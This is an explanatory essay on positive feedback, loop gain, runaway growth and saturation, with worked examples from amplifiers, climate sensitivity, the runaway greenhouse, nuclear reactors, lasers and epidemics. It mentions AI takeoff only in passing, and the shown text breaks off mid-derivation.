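# Positive feedback, runaway growth and what ends it, from amplifiers to AI takeoff

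## What is a feedback loop, and what does its gain measure?

In positive feedback, the result of a change returns to its source and causes more change in the same direction. This happens in electronic circuits, chemical reactions, populations, climates and financial markets. A small disturbance can grow until a device burns out or a population exhausts its food, although many positive loops only enlarge a disturbance somewhat and then settle. In negative feedback, the returning change opposes the original one, as when a thermostat cuts the heating because a room is too warm. Engineers developed much of the theory for amplifiers in the first half of the twentieth century, and biologists, economists and climate scientists later adopted it. Positive feedback also underlies the argument that AI systems able to improve AI research could rapidly increase their own capability.

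### A microphone and its loudspeaker

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which one quantity affects a second, which may affect a third, until the effect reaches the first quantity again. A public address system contains such a loop by accident. The microphone picks up a singer, the amplifier strengthens the signal, the loudspeaker plays it into the hall, and some of that sound travels back to the microphone. If the returning sound arrives in step with the sound already there, the two add up and the loop is positive. If it arrives half a cycle late, its peaks meet the other sound's troughs, so the two partly cancel and the loop is negative. The words "positive" and "negative" describe only the direction of the effect, so a positive loop can still do harm, such as wrecking a loudspeaker.

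Suppose the amplifier and loudspeaker make the sound fifty times stronger, and one hundredth of that strength gets back to the microphone. A small change at the microphone then returns at 50 × 1/100 = 0.5 times its original size. The factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change is the loop gain, written g. The time the trip takes is the loop delay, which corresponds to the duration between input and output in the definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback*. Sound, for example, takes about 0.01 seconds to cross three and a half metres of air.

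Most loops outside electronics include a store. Specialists in system dynamics, which uses simulation to study systems with such loops, call the store a stock (or level) and the rate at which it fills or drains a flow. The balance of a savings account is a stock, and the interest it earns each year is a flow. Richardson, in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, assumes that every loop that matters for a system's behaviour contains at least one stock. He defines a loop's polarity by how a slight increase in the stock x changes its net inflow, dx/dt. The loop is positive if the inflow rises and negative if it falls.

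### What the trips add up to

Let the singer hold a note that reaches the microphone with strength 1. One trip later a copy of strength g joins it, after two trips a copy of strength g², and so on. The total S approaches

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + ...

Multiply both sides by g, and the right-hand side becomes the same series without its first term, i.e. gS = S − 1. Rearranging gives

S = 1/(1 − g).

The amplification factor is the total response divided by the response without feedback. For a loop gain g below 1, it equals 1/(1 − g), so a loop gain of 0.5 doubles the response, 0.9 multiplies it by 10 and 0.99 multiplies it by 100. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the loop gain by 10% but makes the response ten times larger. When g is close to 1, a small error in estimating it therefore causes a large error in the predicted total.

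The derivation assumes that the series has a finite sum. Its first n terms add up to (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), and gⁿ shrinks to nothing only if g lies between −1 and 1. At g = 1 every trip adds another full copy of the note. At g = 1.1 the first ten terms add up to about 16 and the first fifty to about 1,160, while the formula returns −10. That number is the one level at which the input and the returning signal would exactly balance, but any departure from it grows, and a microphone that starts from silence moves away from it from the outset. (A real howl levels off because the amplifier's gain falls near its power limit.)

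| Loop gain per trip | Amplification of a steady input | Fate of a single click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | halves every trip |
| 0.9 | 10 | halves in 6.6 trips |
| 0.99 | 100 | halves in 69 trips |
| 1 | no finite value | returns at full strength every trip |
| 1.1 | no finite value | doubles in 7.3 trips |

The right-hand column also shows that high amplification builds up slowly. At g = 0.99, the microphone needs about 69 trips to reach half its final level.

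### Three quantities called gain

People use "gain" loosely to mean the multiplication per trip around the loop, the total amplification, or the growth per unit of time. Total amplification is finite only while the multiplication per trip stays below one. Growth per unit of time also depends on the loop delay. The continuous growth rate is ln(g) divided by the delay, where g is the multiplication per trip. A gain of 1.1 per trip doubles a signal in about 7.3 trips, which takes 0.07 seconds if each trip takes 0.01 seconds and 7.3 years if each trip takes a year.

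Richardson works through a less tidy case, a company that lives on new products. Revenue pays for developing products, which bring in more revenue. The loop gain is the share of revenue spent on development, multiplied by a product's lifetime revenue and divided by its total development cost. Lifetime revenue is the yearly revenue per product times the years it stays on the market, and total development cost is the yearly cost times the years development takes. The company grows if the gain is above one and shrinks if it is below. When growth is slow, its rate is roughly the gain minus one, divided by the sum of three delays: the product's life on the market, the period over which the company averages its revenue, and the time it needs to adjust its development programme. A gain of 1.1 and delays totalling ten years give growth of about 1 percent a year. The averaging and adjustment times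 don't affect the gain, so shortening them speeds up growth or decline without changing which of the two occurs.

### From radio sets to cybernetics

Radio engineers used positive feedback in the regenerative receiver, a design of the 1910s that returned part of an amplifier's output to its input to strengthen very weak signals. Feedback can increase the gain of a single stage a thousandfold, which by the formula requires a loop gain of 0.999. If the loop gain then rises by one part in a thousand, the receiver reaches the point of oscillation, so operators had to adjust the feedback almost continuously. In 1934 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, described the opposite arrangement, in which an amplifier has far more gain than it needs and negative feedback removes most of it to improve accuracy. The textbook chapter *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* gives the resulting gain as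 K/(1 + βK), where K is the amplifier's own gain and β is the fraction of output that returns. The sign is plus because the feedback is negative. With K = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the overall gain is 99.9. If ageing parts halve K, the overall gain drops only to 99.8.

Delay limits how much negative feedback an amplifier can use. *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* includes a three-stage amplifier that becomes unstable when the loop gain exceeds 1 with positive feedback or 8 with negative feedback. The second limit follows from the first. Each stage delays the signal, and at one frequency the three delays add up to half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error. Each stage also halves the signal at that frequency, so the three together reduce it to an eighth, and a nominal gain of 8 becomes an actual gain of 1.

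Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, extended feedback control from machines to animals, and he and his followers later applied it to economies, societies and even ethics. *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* says that time has "somewhat diminished this glorious vision", though the technique remains in use. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, objected that the new science had concentrated on loops that counteract deviations and neglected those that amplify them. In his best-known example, a farmer happens to settle on a uniform plain. Others follow, somebody opens a tool shop, the shop becomes a meeting place, and a village and then a city grow around it. A historian looking for a geographical reason for the city's position would find none, since "similar conditions may result in dissimilar products". Whether a city grows depends on the loop's gain as well as its direction, however, and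 Maruyama doesn't give the gain. If each farm attracts half a farm more on average, the first settler's arrival leads to only two farms in all.

### Ashby's puzzle

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had run into this difficulty in 1956. He considered two variables, x and y. At every step, each takes half of the other's previous value. If both start at 10, they go to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on towards zero. Yet each has a positive effect on the other. If y starts at 12 instead of 10, x goes to 6 instead of 5. Someone reasoning only in words would call this a vicious circle and predict an explosion. Ashby took the example as evidence that the concept of feedback was inadequate for understanding complex systems.

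Loop gain largely explains why Ashby's system converges. A change in x reaches y at half strength and returns to x at a quarter, so g = 0.25 and the disturbance dies out, as in a public address system with the volume turned down. Richardson instead attributes the convergence to a second loop. The change in x at each step is ½y − x. The ½y term belongs to the positive loop. The −x term removes the old value of x each time, which makes it a negative loop. The verbal description leaves out this negative loop, although it is the stronger of the two.

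He makes the argument in full for the consumption multiplier of economics. People spend a fraction c of their average income x, government spending G comes on top, and average income adjusts to total income over a time T:

dx/dt = (G + cx − x)/T.

A small rise in x changes the net inflow by (c − 1)/T per unit. This is negative because people spend less than their whole income, so income settles. Richardson says that the negative loop dominates, and he concludes that "gain" isn't needed to explain positive loops that converge. He is right about the direction of movement, but the gain is still needed to explain its size. Income settles at G/(1 − c), which is the amplification formula again. A community that spends half its income and one that spends nine tenths have the same dominant polarity, but their multipliers are 2 and 10.

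The idea of dominance is most useful when the balance between loops changes. In the logistic equation, dx/dt = ax − bx², the first term drives growth and the second restrains it. An extra unit of x changes dx/dt by a − 2bx, which is positive while x is small and becomes negative once x passes a/(2b), half its final level. Dominance then shifts from the positive loop to the negative one without outside intervention. Richardson shows that dominance cannot shift this way in a linear system with a single stock, because an extra unit has the same effect at every level.

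A positive loop can seem to be settling even if its gain is not low. Ashford (1995), in *Unexpected Behaviors in Higher-Order Positive Feedback Loops*, simulated two stocks, each of which fills at a rate equal to the size of the other. When they start at −1 and 1, both fade smoothly to zero. When they start at −0.99 and 1, they first approach zero and then move away from it exponentially, because the sum of the two stocks feeds its own growth and stays constant only if it is exactly zero. Ashby's pair returns to zero after any disturbance, while Ashford's returns after almost none, so the two can be told apart by disturbing them but not by recording their undisturbed behaviour.

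In some systems, the sign of the feedback does not determine stability. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, constructed a nonlinear system that converges to zero under either sign. The effect of the control signal reverses repeatedly as the signal strengthens, so a signal that at first pushes the system away from zero eventually pushes it back. They acknowledge that the example could be called artificial, and claim only that such systems exist.

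### Two thresholds

A loop gain above one means that a disturbance grows, but not necessarily that its growth rate rises. Discussions of feedback often confuse the two. Money at 5 percent compound interest would grow without limit, but it would take 14.2 years to double each time. The doubling time would shorten only if the percentage itself increased. A signal that grows by a factor of 1.1 on each of four trips around the loop ends at 1.46 times its original strength. If the factors are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, it ends at 2.40 times. Some equations in which the rate keeps rising reach infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth never does.

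An observer can easily mistake growing yearly additions for a rising proportional growth rate. In the logistic equation, the proportional rate is a − bx, where x is the current size, so it falls from the start as x grows. The amount added each year still increases until x reaches half its maximum, and anyone who watches only the yearly additions will report acceleration for that whole period.

The growth rate can also rise while the loop gain stays constant, if each trip around the loop takes less time. At a gain of 1.1 per trip, shortening the trip from a year to six months cuts the doubling time from 7.3 years to about 3.6.

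## When does positive feedback become runaway, and how fast?

A positive feedback loop runs away when its loop gain exceeds one, and how fast it grows then depends on the gain and the loop delay. Earth's climate has several strong positive feedbacks, but their combined gain is below one, so a given push produces a limited amount of warming. Operators of a nuclear reactor take the gain slightly above one every time they raise the power. They can do this safely only because a small share of the neutrons arrives late, which slows the growth enough to control it.

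### Warming with a gain below one

The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre (W/m²), averaged over its whole surface, and radiates about as much heat back to space. Extra carbon dioxide traps some of that heat. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), estimates that doubling carbon dioxide produces a surplus of 3.93 W/m². The surface then warms until the Earth again radiates as much energy as it absorbs. If nothing but temperature changed, about 1.2 °C of warming would restore the balance.

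Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight, and the clouds shift as well. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, put all of this into one equation. ΔR is the initial surplus, λ₀ is the warming per W/m² without feedbacks (0.30 to 0.31 °C), and C is the extra heat that each degree of warming brings in:

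ΔT = λ₀(ΔR + CΔT).

Collecting the terms in ΔT gives

ΔT = λ₀ΔR/(1 − f), with f = λ₀C.

The numerator is the 1.2 °C, and the feedback factor f is the loop gain. A factor of 0.5 gives 2.4 °C of warming, 0.6 gives 3.0 °C and 0.75 gives 4.8 °C. Some climate scientists swap the terms "feedback factor" and "gain", so any quoted value needs a definition.

When several feedbacks act together, their factors add up, and they cause more warming than the sum of what each would cause alone. Roe and Baker cite a set of climate models with an average factor of 0.42 for water vapour (combined with changes in how fast air cools with height), 0.17 for clouds and 0.11 for the reflectivity of snow and ice. Acting alone, these would add about 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 °C to the original 1.2 °C, for a total of 2.5 °C. Acting together, they have a factor of 0.70, and the total is 4.0 °C. The total is higher because each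 feedback also amplifies the warming that the others cause. For example, the warming from melting ice evaporates more water, which causes further warming.

### Why the total stays finite

A warmer body radiates more heat. For the Earth, this extra loss, called the Planck response, is about 3.3 W/m² per degree, the inverse of λ₀. With f at 0.6, the amplifying feedbacks offset 2.0 W/m² of it, leaving a net loss of 1.3 W/m² per degree. Each degree of warming therefore reduces the original surplus of 3.93 W/m² by 1.3 W/m², and the surplus reaches zero after 3 °C.

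Climate scientists often count the Planck response as one of the feedbacks, which makes the total negative. Forster and colleagues estimate this total at −1.16 W/m² per degree from the study of individual processes, with a very likely range of −1.81 to −0.51. Roe and Baker describe the same climate but count the Planck response as part of the baseline, so the remaining feedbacks add up to a positive number.

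The value of f thus depends on what the baseline includes. In the example above, moving water vapour into the baseline would raise the warming "without feedbacks" from 1.2 to about 2.1 °C. The feedback factor would then cover only clouds and ice, and would fall from 0.70 to 0.28/0.58, or 0.48. The predicted warming would still be 4.0 °C. The threshold would also stay the same, because with either baseline f reaches one exactly when the net loss per degree falls to zero.

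As long as f stays below one, a longer delay in this kind of loop postpones the final temperature without raising it. Water vapour responds to warming within days, whereas ice sheets take millennia and the ocean absorbs heat for centuries. If carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years. The IPCC chapter's best estimate of the warming at that point is 1.8 °C, compared with 3 °C once the planet is back in balance.

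### A small error in f and a large one in degrees

Dividing by 1 − f turns a symmetric uncertainty in f into an uncertainty in warming with a long upper tail. In Roe and Baker's main illustration, f follows a bell curve centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The central value gives 3.4 °C of warming. Values one standard deviation below and above it give 2.5 °C and 5.5 °C, and values two standard deviations below and above give 2.0 °C and 13 °C.

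The formula for the probability density of the warming shows where the tail comes from:

h(ΔT) = (ΔT₀/ΔT²) × h_f(1 − ΔT₀/ΔT),

where ΔT₀ is the 1.2 °C and h_f is the bell curve for f. The factor in front measures how much of the range of f corresponds to one degree of warming. Warming between 3 and 4 °C covers values of f from 0.60 to 0.70. Warming between 8 and 9 °C covers only 0.850 to 0.867. At high temperatures, then, a tiny difference in f separates outcomes that are degrees apart.

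Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the physical processes would do little to narrow the range of warming. This is true of the interval they singled out. If the standard deviation of f halves from 0.20 to 0.10 around a centre of 0.65, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C remains at 18 percent. But the chance that f lies above the value for 8 °C drops from 16 percent to 2 percent, and the range within one standard deviation shrinks from 2.2–8.0 °C to 2.7–4.8 °C. Hannart (2009) and colleagues objected on these lines. Within the same framework, they found, a smaller spread in the feedbacks reduces the spread in climate sensitivity almost proportionally. (Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide.)

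A more basic objection came from Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*. The formula ΔT₀/(1 − f) is linear: it assumes that each degree of warming changes the energy balance by the same amount as the last. It is the first term of a longer expansion, and near f = 1 that term almost vanishes, so the terms left out decide the result. Keeping one more gives

(1 − f)ΔT/λ₀ + a(ΔT)² = ΔR,

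where a measures how the net heat loss per degree changes as the planet warms. At f = 1 the first term disappears and ΔT = √(ΔR/a), which is finite for any positive a. With a surplus of 4 W/m² and a at 0.1, the warming is 6.3 °C where the linear formula predicts infinity. They called the long tail the product of an inappropriate linearisation.

Roe and Baker (2011) replied in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepting the algebra but disputing the numbers. They collected twelve values of a from published climate simulations, and all lay between about −0.06 and 0.06. Removing the skew would require a positive value almost ten times as large. In four of the twelve cases a was negative, which makes the tail longer. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) countered in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* that these values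 left out the part of a that comes from the curvature of the radiation law itself. They added that the skew also requires a broad and symmetric error in f, which Roe and Baker had assumed rather than shown.

The missing curvature is too small to settle the matter. For a simple black body at the Earth's effective radiating temperature, 255 K, it adds about 0.02 to a. Working through the quadratic shows where the objection has force (here λ₀ is 0.3 and the surplus 4 W/m²):

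| Feedback factor f | a = 0.06 | a = 0 (linear) | a = −0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.0 °C | 3.4 °C | 4.4 °C |
| 0.9 | 5.8 °C | 12 °C | no nearby balance |

The linear formula is fairly accurate at the values of f that most models produce, but far out in the tail its result can be too high or too low. The bottom right-hand entry is a runaway because the heat loss per degree shrinks so fast that warming can't eliminate the surplus, and the temperature has to move to some quite different state. The IPCC chapter projects that the net heat loss per degree will weaken as the planet warms, which corresponds to a negative a.

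### The assessed range

In 1979 the Charney Report, an early review of the evidence, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, based on two climate models. Forster and colleagues give a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. They consider a value below 1.5 °C virtually excluded but cannot rule out one above 5 °C. Researchers still use these figures, for example in the analysis of climate simulations in *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026). In June 2026, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) put the next IPCC assessment around two years away.

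The likely range extends 0.5 °C below the best estimate and 1 °C above it. The corresponding feedback factors range from 0.52 to 0.70, almost symmetric around the best estimate of 0.60. The temperature range is still skewed as Roe and Baker described, but it has narrowed more than they expected. Part of the narrowing came from better understanding of cloud feedback, whose uncertainty range fell by about half between the two most recent IPCC assessments. The rest came from evidence that doesn't rely on the feedback formula, such as temperature records and past climates.

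### Where the climate can cross the threshold

Zaliapin and Ghil argue that a small push causes a very large response only near a tipping point, where f reaches one. They do not claim that the climate is insensitive. They illustrated the tipping point with a simple model in which ice cover, and so reflectivity, depends on temperature. At present levels of sunlight, the model has a warm equilibrium, a deep-frozen one and, about 10 °C below the warm one, an unstable equilibrium between them. If sunlight fell by about 10 percent, the warm equilibrium would disappear and the planet would freeze over.

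Roe and Baker pointed out that this model's present-day Earth is at 300 K, about 12 degrees too warm, and that the model would be unstable at the real temperature. Zaliapin and Ghil replied that they wanted to show a qualitative effect and that anyone could tune the parameters. The 10 percent figure is therefore not a forecast. Several more detailed models also have a cold tipping point. But the Sun was 25 to 30 percent fainter four billion years ago, and as far as anyone knows, the Earth did not freeze then.

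On the hot side, a runaway greenhouse begins when the heat a planet radiates to space stops rising with its surface temperature. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, call it a common misconception that this is the familiar water-vapour feedback grown stronger. A planet loses heat to space mainly from the layer above which the air is thin enough for infrared light to escape. On Earth today that layer warms with the surface, so the loss increases. In a hot atmosphere made mostly of steam, the temperature at each pressure follows the condensation curve of water. Further evaporation adds steam at the bottom and leaves the upper layers as they were. The radiating layer then stays at the same temperature, and the planet loses the same amount of heat however hot its surface becomes, so the net loss per degree is zero and f equals one.

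The ceiling on outgoing radiation is called the Simpson-Nakajima limit. Goldblatt and Watson cite values of 290 and 310 W/m² from older calculations. A finer calculation in 2013 gave about 282 W/m², and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a published range of 280 to 310 W/m² for a planet of the Earth's mass. *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?* (2021) explains that when a gas such as nitrogen is mixed into the steam, outgoing radiation overshoots the limit as the surface warms, then falls back towards it. While the radiation is falling, a hotter surface loses less heat than a cooler one, so f is above one and the runaway has begun.

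A planet that absorbs more sunlight than the limit can't get rid of the excess. Its surface heats up until it reaches about 1,400 K, where it glows in the near-infrared. Water vapour blocks little of that light, so the heat escapes and a new balance forms. By then the whole ocean has evaporated. As it evaporates, the growing weight of steam raises the boiling point above 100 °C (373 K), so some liquid remains up to 647 K.

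The process would be slow by human standards. Spread evenly over the globe, the ocean amounts to about 2.7 million kilograms of water per square metre, and each kilogram takes about 2.5 million joules to evaporate. An energy surplus of 10 W/m² would take more than 20,000 years to supply that much heat.

Goldblatt and Watson think it unlikely that carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse, even in principle. The Earth absorbs 239 W/m², well under the limit of 282 W/m², so it can still reach a balance at some higher temperature. To exceed the limit under today's Sun, the planet would have to reflect less than about 18 percent of incoming light instead of 30 percent. Goldblatt and Watson found almost all the evidence to be against the climate scientist James Hansen's 2009 claim that burning all fossil fuels, tar sands included, would make a runaway certain. But they said the physics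 of hot, cloudy, steam-laden atmospheres is poorly understood, and they could not exclude a jump to a much warmer climate short of a full runaway. Venus went through a runaway in the past, and the Earth probably will in about two billion years as the Sun brightens.

### Fission and the late neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fission releases two or three new neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The loop gain of this chain reaction is the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Most neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, and engineers can hold k very close to one by changing how many are lost.

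When k is below one, a pile of uranium amplifies a weak neutron source by 1/(1 − k), just as the public address system amplifies a steady note. Physicists use this to find the threshold without crossing it. As they add fuel, they plot the inverse of the neutron count, which falls toward zero as k approaches one.

When the gain is above one, the speed of growth depends heavily on the delay around the loop. In a water-cooled reactor, a neutron typically takes about 0.0001 seconds from its release to cause the next fission. If k were 1.001 and every neutron took that long, the reaction would go round the loop 10,000 times in a second and grow by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, which is too fast for any operator to respond.

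Fortunately, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the radioactive decay of the fission fragments, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. They add 0.0065 × 13 seconds, or about 0.085 seconds, to the average delay, which is hundreds of times the delay of the prompt neutrons released by the fission itself. With an effective loop delay of roughly 0.1 seconds, there are about ten trips around the loop per second, so at k = 1.001 the power grows by about 1 percent in a second.

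This averaging works only while the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. The prompt ones make up 99.35 percent of the total, so their own loop gain is 0.9935k. At k = 1.001 that is 0.9945, which is below one. Each delayed neutron starts a prompt chain that amplifies it about 180 times and then dies out, and further growth has to wait for the next delayed neutrons. Prompt criticality is the point at which the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, at a k of 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065. Beyond it, the reactor no longer waits. At k = 1.00755 the prompt gain is 1.001 and the 22,000-fold growth per second becomes real. An increase of less than 0.7 percent in k has turned a rise of 1 percent a second into an explosion of power. (Many reactors lose gain as they heat up, which can end such a burst without an operator.)

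Reactor physicists call the distance from k = 1 to prompt criticality one dollar, or a hundred cents. The first reactor went only about nine cents past k = 1. Enrico Fermi's team had stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, and on 2 December 1942 they withdrew the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. The reported k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled about every two minutes. This is close to the doubling time calculated from an effective delay of 0.1 seconds, which is ln 2 × 0.1/0.0006, or 116 seconds. At that rate, power would grow from half a watt to a kilowatt in 22 minutes.

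Neutrons spend longer in graphite than in water, roughly a thousandth of a second per trip. If all of them had been prompt, the same k would have doubled the count every 1.2 seconds, and the pile would have gone from half a watt to a kilowatt in 13 seconds. The Chicago pile, later a favourite analogy in arguments about AI, would run away whether or not some neutrons were late, because its gain was above one. The speed of the growth depended on both the gain and the delay, and the few late neutrons gave Fermi minutes to push the rod back in.

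## How does saturation bring growth to a stop?

Fermi needed a control rod to end his chain reaction, but many other runaways end without intervention. They saturate, meaning that the loop gain falls as the quantity grows, until growth stops. A howling public address system stops getting louder when its amplifier reaches maximum power, and an epidemic stops growing as the disease runs out of people to infect.

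### Average gain and marginal gain

An amplifier that multiplies every signal by the same factor has one gain, but a saturating amplifier has two, which can differ widely. Suppose one trip round a loop turns a signal of strength x into tanh(2x), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This function roughly equals its argument when the argument is small, and it never exceeds 1. A faint signal therefore roughly doubles on each trip. A signal that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95, and then settles at about 0.96.

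The average gain is the output divided by the input, tanh(2x)/x. The marginal gain, which is the loop gain in the strict sense, is the change in output per unit of a small change in input, 2(1 − tanh²(2x)).

| Signal x | Average gain | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.85 | 1.57 |
| 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

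Growth stops where the average gain is one, because the signal then returns as strong as it left. Whether it stays there depends on the marginal gain, the factor by which a small change is multiplied on each trip around the loop. Here the marginal gain is 0.17, so an accidental rise of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0017 after one trip and 0.0003 after two, and the state is stable. A silent loop is also in balance, since tanh(0) = 0, but its marginal gain is 2, so even the slightest noise grows.

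The amount that each trip adds to the signal peaks at x = 0.44, where the marginal gain drops below one. Later trips add less, but the signal still more than doubles before it stops growing.

The final level depends much more on the amplifier's limit than on its initial gain. If faint signals quadrupled on each trip around the loop instead of doubling, the signal would reach its final level in about half as many trips, but that level would rise only from 0.96 to just under 1.

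### Oscillators and lasers

In a real circuit the signal is usually a wave, and a saturating amplifier clips its peaks. Control engineers express the effect as a describing function. They divide the strength of the output at the input's own frequency by the strength of the input, which gives an average gain for waves. For an amplifier that passes signals unchanged up to a limit T and cuts off anything above it, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) derives

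N(A) = (2/π)[arcsin(T/A) + (T/A)√(1 − (T/A)²)],

where A is the amplitude of the input wave and is at least T. The gain is 1 at A = T, falls to 0.61 at twice that amplitude and keeps falling towards zero.

Oscillator designers rely on this decline. Engineering LibreTexts' *Describing Function* analyses a three-stage negative-feedback circuit of the type that becomes unstable at a nominal loop gain of 8. The designer sets the nominal gain to 10, so at the critical frequency the actual gain is 10/8, or 1.25, and the oscillation grows. It stops growing when the limiter's gain falls to 0.8, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. By the formula, this happens at an amplitude of about 1.45 times the limit. If the wave grows slightly larger, the limiter's gain falls further and the wave shrinks back.

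The describing function ignores the overtones that clipping creates. This causes little error here because the strongest overtone, which has 14 percent of the main wave's strength as it leaves the limiter, is down to 0.8 percent after passing through the rest of the circuit.

A limiter of this kind can't start an oscillation in a simple loop whose gain is too low. In one MIT OpenCourseWare example, the gain at the critical frequency is 0.84, and a small disturbance dies out. The same loop oscillates if a relay replaces the limiter. A relay gives full output in one direction or the other for even the smallest input, so its average gain grows without limit as the signal shrinks.

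In some circuits, though, falling gain causes oscillation. Engineering LibreTexts describes a negative-feedback amplifier that is stable at full gain but becomes unstable if the gain falls by a factor of between 8 and 60,000. Stability depends on how much the circuit delays a signal at the frequency where the loop gain has dropped to one. At full gain, this frequency lies above a middle band in which the delay is more than half a cycle. A signal of more than about a ten-thousandth of a volt saturates the amplifier enough to lower the frequency into that band, and an oscillation then builds up to 0.73 volts. Switching on the power can be enough to start it.

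Lasers settle in much the same way as ordinary oscillators. A power source excites atoms between two mirrors, and light that passes an excited atom can make it emit more light of the same kind. On each round trip, the light gains a share g from the atoms and loses a share at the mirrors and elsewhere. Every emission uses up an excited atom, so bright light lowers the gain. In the simplest model,

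g = g₀/(1 + I/Iₛ),

where g₀ is the gain for faint light, I is the intensity and Iₛ is the intensity at which the gain has halved. The light brightens until g equals the losses. If the losses are 2 percent and g₀ is 3 percent, the intensity settles at half of Iₛ. Raising the power until g₀ is 6 percent makes the light four times as bright, but the gain of the running laser is still 2 percent. Physicists call this gain clamping.

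### Running out of food and of people

A laser's power source keeps replacing the excited atoms. Bacteria in a sealed flask have only the food they started with. Let y be the size of the colony and L the size it would reach if it turned all the food into bacteria. The food left is then proportional to L − y. If each bacterium multiplies at a rate proportional to the remaining food, the colony grows as

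dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L),

which is the logistic equation again, with k as the initial growth rate. The colony doesn't exceed L, because at L nothing remains to feed further growth.

An epidemic continues past the point at which its gain falls to one. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose it is 2.5. When only a share s of the population is still susceptible, each case causes 2.5s others, because the remaining contacts are with people who have already had the disease. This number falls to one when s is 0.4. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the general threshold for herd immunity as a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population infected, which is 60 percent here.

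At that point many people are still ill. The simplest epidemic model shows how many. For every recovery there are R₀s new infections, so each new infection comes with 1/(R₀s) recoveries and changes the number of infectious people by 1 − 1/(R₀s). Adding up these changes from the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, gives the infectious share i:

i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R₀.

At s = 0.4 this is 0.23, so the number of infectious people peaks at 23 percent of the population and then falls. (New infections per day peak earlier, when about 40 percent have caught the disease, because they also depend on how many people are left to infect.) But those 23 percent go on infecting others, who infect others in turn, and the chains take time to die out. The epidemic ends when i returns to zero, at s = 0.107. By then 89 percent of the population has caught the disease, 29 percentage points more than at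 the threshold.

The overshoot comes from infectious people, whose number peaks just as the gain falls to one. If all of them went into perfect isolation that day, the epidemic would end at 60 percent, and a new case from outside would not start another. The overshoot is larger relative to the threshold in mild epidemics. At an R₀ of 1.1, the threshold is 9 percent and the final total is 18 percent, almost double. At an R₀ of 4, the figures are 75 and 98 percent.

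These totals are for a population that mixes at random and doesn't change its behaviour. People with many contacts tend to catch a disease first, and once they are immune, it spreads less easily than in the model. People who stay at home when they hear of an outbreak also lower the gain, but only while they stay there.

### Reactor pulses that stop themselves

Operators can deliberately take TRIGA research reactors past prompt criticality. General Atomics, which designed the reactors in the 1950s, mixed the uranium fuel with zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to cause fission. When the fuel heats up, the vibrating hydrogen atoms pass energy back to the neutrons, and more of these faster neutrons leave the fuel rod before they can split a nucleus. Uranium-238 in the hot fuel also captures more neutrons. *Evaluation of reactor pulse experiments* (Svajger,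 Calic and colleagues, 2024) attributes 15 to 30 percent of the effect to this capture and the rest to the faster neutrons. Because the hydrogen is in the fuel itself, the gain falls as soon as the fuel heats up. Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) had already found that the heating of the fuel, rather than steam bubbles in the cooling water, was the main limit on a burst.

To make a pulse, operators first hold the reactor at about 100 watts. Compressed air then shoots one control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. Ravnik (2026), in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*, derives what follows from a model usually named after Fuchs and Nordheim. Let ρ′ be the reactivity beyond prompt criticality (reactivity is roughly k − 1), l the time between generations of prompt neutrons, P the power and E the energy released so far. Each unit of energy heats the fuel and removes reactivity γ, so

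dP/dt = (ρ′ − γE)P/l.

Power is the rate at which energy appears, P = dE/dt. Dividing one equation by the other gives dP/dE = (ρ′ − γE)/l, and adding up from a negligible start gives

P = (ρ′E − γE²/2)/l.

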